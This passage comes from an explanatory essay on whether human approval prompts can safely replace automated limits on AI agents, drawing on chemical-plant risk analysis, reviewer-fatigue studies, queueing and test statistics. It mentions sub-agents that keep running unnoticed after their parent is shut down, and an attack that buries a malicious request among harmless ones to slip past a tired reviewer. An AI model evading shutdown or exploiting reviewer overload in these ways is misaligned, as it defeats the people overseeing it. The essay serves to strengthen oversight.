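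Even a supervisor that good would leave the company more exposed to a single large loss. A hundred losses of $200 and one loss of $20,000 count the same in expected harm, but a small company may survive the hundred small losses and be bankrupted by the large one. Where a single loss could be ruinous, the team should look at the largest possible loss before the average.

A cap also covers actions that no reviewer sees. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that when an agent has started other agents and somebody shuts down the first one, the others may keep running unnoticed. It recommends limits on the number of such agents, on how often they call outside services, and on the resources they use. A person waiting for an approval prompt would not help, because the remaining agents might not send one.

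### What chemical plants assume about people

Chemical plants have long had to quantify how far they can rely on a person. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something could start an accident, then multiply that by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and an automatic shutoff fails one time in 100. The plant can expect a spill once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year). This multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated, so engineers give credit only to layers that share no weakness.

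This example uses the usual failure rate for a person. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails once in ten demands. If they take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim one failure in 100. Anthropic's testers failed more than eight times in ten, so a team that used the usual figure for its approval prompts could underestimate the harm almost ninefold.

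Even in chemical plants, operators may succeed less than 90 percent of the time. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to make sure operators reach that 90 percent.

Engineers also have to justify the credit they give a human response. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out conditions for doing so, drawn partly from industry guidelines. Approval prompts satisfy some of these conditions better than others.

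| Condition for crediting a person | How an approval prompt compares |
| --- | --- |
| The person has time to respond, preferably more than five minutes in a control room or ten in the plant. | Usually good, because the action waits for an answer. |
| The person did not cause the problem. | Poor if the user who gave a careless instruction also approves the result. |
| The person follows explicit criteria and instructions. | Often poor, because many prompts show a command and leave the user to judge it. |
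| The person does not have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. | Poor when an agent proposes something the user has never seen. |
| The company tests the response regularly and audits the tests. | Possible, but the team has to create the tests. |

The condition about causes is easy to overlook. Bridges and colleagues reason that whatever caused an operator's first mistake, such as fatigue or missing knowledge, will probably still be present when the operator has to correct it. Someone who told an agent to "clean up the old databases" without remembering that one was still in use is unlikely to remember it when the confirmation prompt appears.

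In slides for engineers, HSE (2016) also rejects credit for operators who have other demands on their time. That condition would rule out most coding agents, because the developer answers their prompts in the middle of other work.

Bridges and colleagues also offer a way to estimate a person's failure rate. They start from a best possible rate of 0.0008 and multiply it for poor conditions and lack of practice. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise good conditions, has an estimated failure rate of about 0.02. Their multiplier for a boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes is 5. This alone would raise the operator's rate to 0.11, above the maximum of 0.1 they allow, so the operator would get no credit. The multipliers are rough because they come partly from their own consulting data.

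They prefer direct testing. At three companies, a supervisor handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. In all 98 tests, operators took the correct action within the time allowed, usually with plenty to spare.

This is decent evidence that trained operators know what to do. If the 12 responses tested were similar enough to pool, the results support a failure rate below about 3 percent. The evidence for any single response is weak, because five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. The card also told the operator about the alarm, so the tests left out noticing, which was the hard part in Anthropic's experiment.

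### How much one person can review

All these calculations use a fixed miss rate, but a person's miss rate can rise with their workload. Removing a limit sends the reviewer the requests it used to block, and the added work may make them miss more problems in other requests.

Turan (2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity*) simulated a reviewer who is perfect up to a certain number of requests and becomes less reliable with each one after that. An imperfect automated check scored 125 actions, and the scores determined which ones the reviewer saw. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before becoming less reliable, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions for review and let 42 percent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57 percent when the reviewer saw every action.

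An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious request among harmless ones. When the check sent 88 percent of routine actions to the simulated reviewer, adding 50 harmless requests gave the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval. When the check sent 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless requests.

Turan's simulation had no human participants, and its main result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. That assumption is plausible, but it is implausible that reviewers start out perfect, as they do in the model, because Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session. A lighter workload would therefore probably help less than it does in the simulation.

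Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could test this. A team can check whether its own reviewers have become less careful by testing them again after several months.

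A reviewer can also fall behind. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) treats requests for approval as a queue, in which waiting times rise sharply as the reviewer approaches full capacity. Suppose one person needs two minutes per request on average and requests arrive at random. At 15 requests an hour, each waits about two minutes before the reviewer gets to it. At 27 an hour, the wait is about 18 minutes, even though the reviews take only 54 minutes of each hour on average.

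Besanson, like AWS, wants the system to refuse any action that nobody reviews in time. In one example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more are denied if nobody decides on them within ten minutes. If silence meant approval, actions would go through without review when the reviewer was busiest. When review is regularly too slow, Besanson recommends adding reviewers, changing which actions need review, or blocking that type of action outright, which amounts to restoring an automated limit.

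One person may also be answering several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied agents that need missing information from the same person and found that the best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue. A policy that considered the whole queue reduced combined delay and effort by 18 to 31 percent, on average, compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't account for missed dangers. The result suggests that a team should count all the prompts a reviewer gets, including those from other agents, when estimating how much attention a new one will get.

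The obvious remedy is to send people fewer requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewing everything to the same depth appears to give every case equal scrutiny but leaves less for each one. It cites a 2025 result in which selecting cases for review caught about 15 percent more problems than reviewing everything, at the same rate of false alarms. But selection has to be very accurate to keep the queue short. A check that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe actions produces 10,000 false alarms for every million safe actions, which would take a person about 92 hours to review at 33 seconds each.

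Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load for each person, with separate figures for different levels of risk. Above that load, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in another reviewer. Such an automated limit on human review seems wise whether or not the review replaces another safeguard.

### A test before removing the limit

A team can find out what it would lose by running the limit and the reviewer together for a while:

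1. Decide which actions the test covers and what counts as dangerous.
2. Show each request to the reviewer before the limit acts, and record both decisions. The limit still blocks whatever it normally would, so a mistaken approval does no more harm than before.
3. Mix in dangerous requests that cannot run, including some that the limit would miss.
4. Count how many of these both safeguards caught, how many only one caught, and how many neither caught.
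5. Record how many safe requests each one blocked and how long the reviewer took.

Deciding which actions are dangerous can be difficult. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, each time in a role with a different attitude to risk. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. People might agree more than these simulated reviewers did, but a team should still settle disputed cases before the test, or the test will measure differences of opinion.

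Reid and colleagues recommend drawing some test requests from past near misses. They also suggest having people judge these cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. If reviewers do well only when they have time, the problem is their workload. If they do badly in both conditions, a lighter workload will not make them a replacement for the limit.

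The lower the miss rate has to be, the more test requests the team needs. A reviewer who misses 5 percent of dangerous requests has just under a 5 percent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row. If the reviewer catches all 59, the team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 percent.

| Miss rate to rule out | Test requests needed, with no misses |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
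| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the reviewer misses one request, the team needs 93 trials instead of 59 to support the same claim that the miss rate is below 5 percent. The trials also have to be independent. The team learns little more from 59 versions of the same deletion command than from one, because a reviewer who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

Test requests should also be rare, or reviewers will start looking for them. If one request in 200 is a test, 59 tests require 11,800 requests. A reviewer who sees 50 a day would need almost a year of working days to get through them. The team can finish sooner by combining several reviewers' results, but the average could look good even if one reviewer approves everything.

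That makes it almost impossible to show that a person has a very low miss rate, but showing a modest one is practical. The shop's manager only has to miss fewer than 55 percent of mistaken requests. If the manager missed five of 20 test requests, the team could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 46 percent, which is low enough. The refund supervisor would need thousands of tests, so the company should keep the cap.

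If the results favour the reviewer, the team can remove the limit for a small group of actions first and keep sending test requests. It should restore the limit if any of the following happens:

- The reviewer approves a test request that would have caused a loss the team could not absorb. One is enough.
- The reviewer's miss rate could plausibly be above the point where the limit becomes the cheaper option.
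- The reviewer catches fewer test requests late in the day or when the queue is long, and the team cannot reduce the workload.
- The agent attempts more dangerous actions than before, or somebody widens its permissions, and the new total exceeds the cost of keeping the limit.
- The reviewer and the remaining safeguards miss the same test requests more often than the team had assumed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends repeating this kind of evaluation whenever the agent, its tools, its environment or the mix of cases changes. A new reviewer is an equally good reason to repeat it. Before the trial starts, the team should write down which results would lead it to restore the limit, because people who have got used to working without the limit will be tempted to explain away a bad result.
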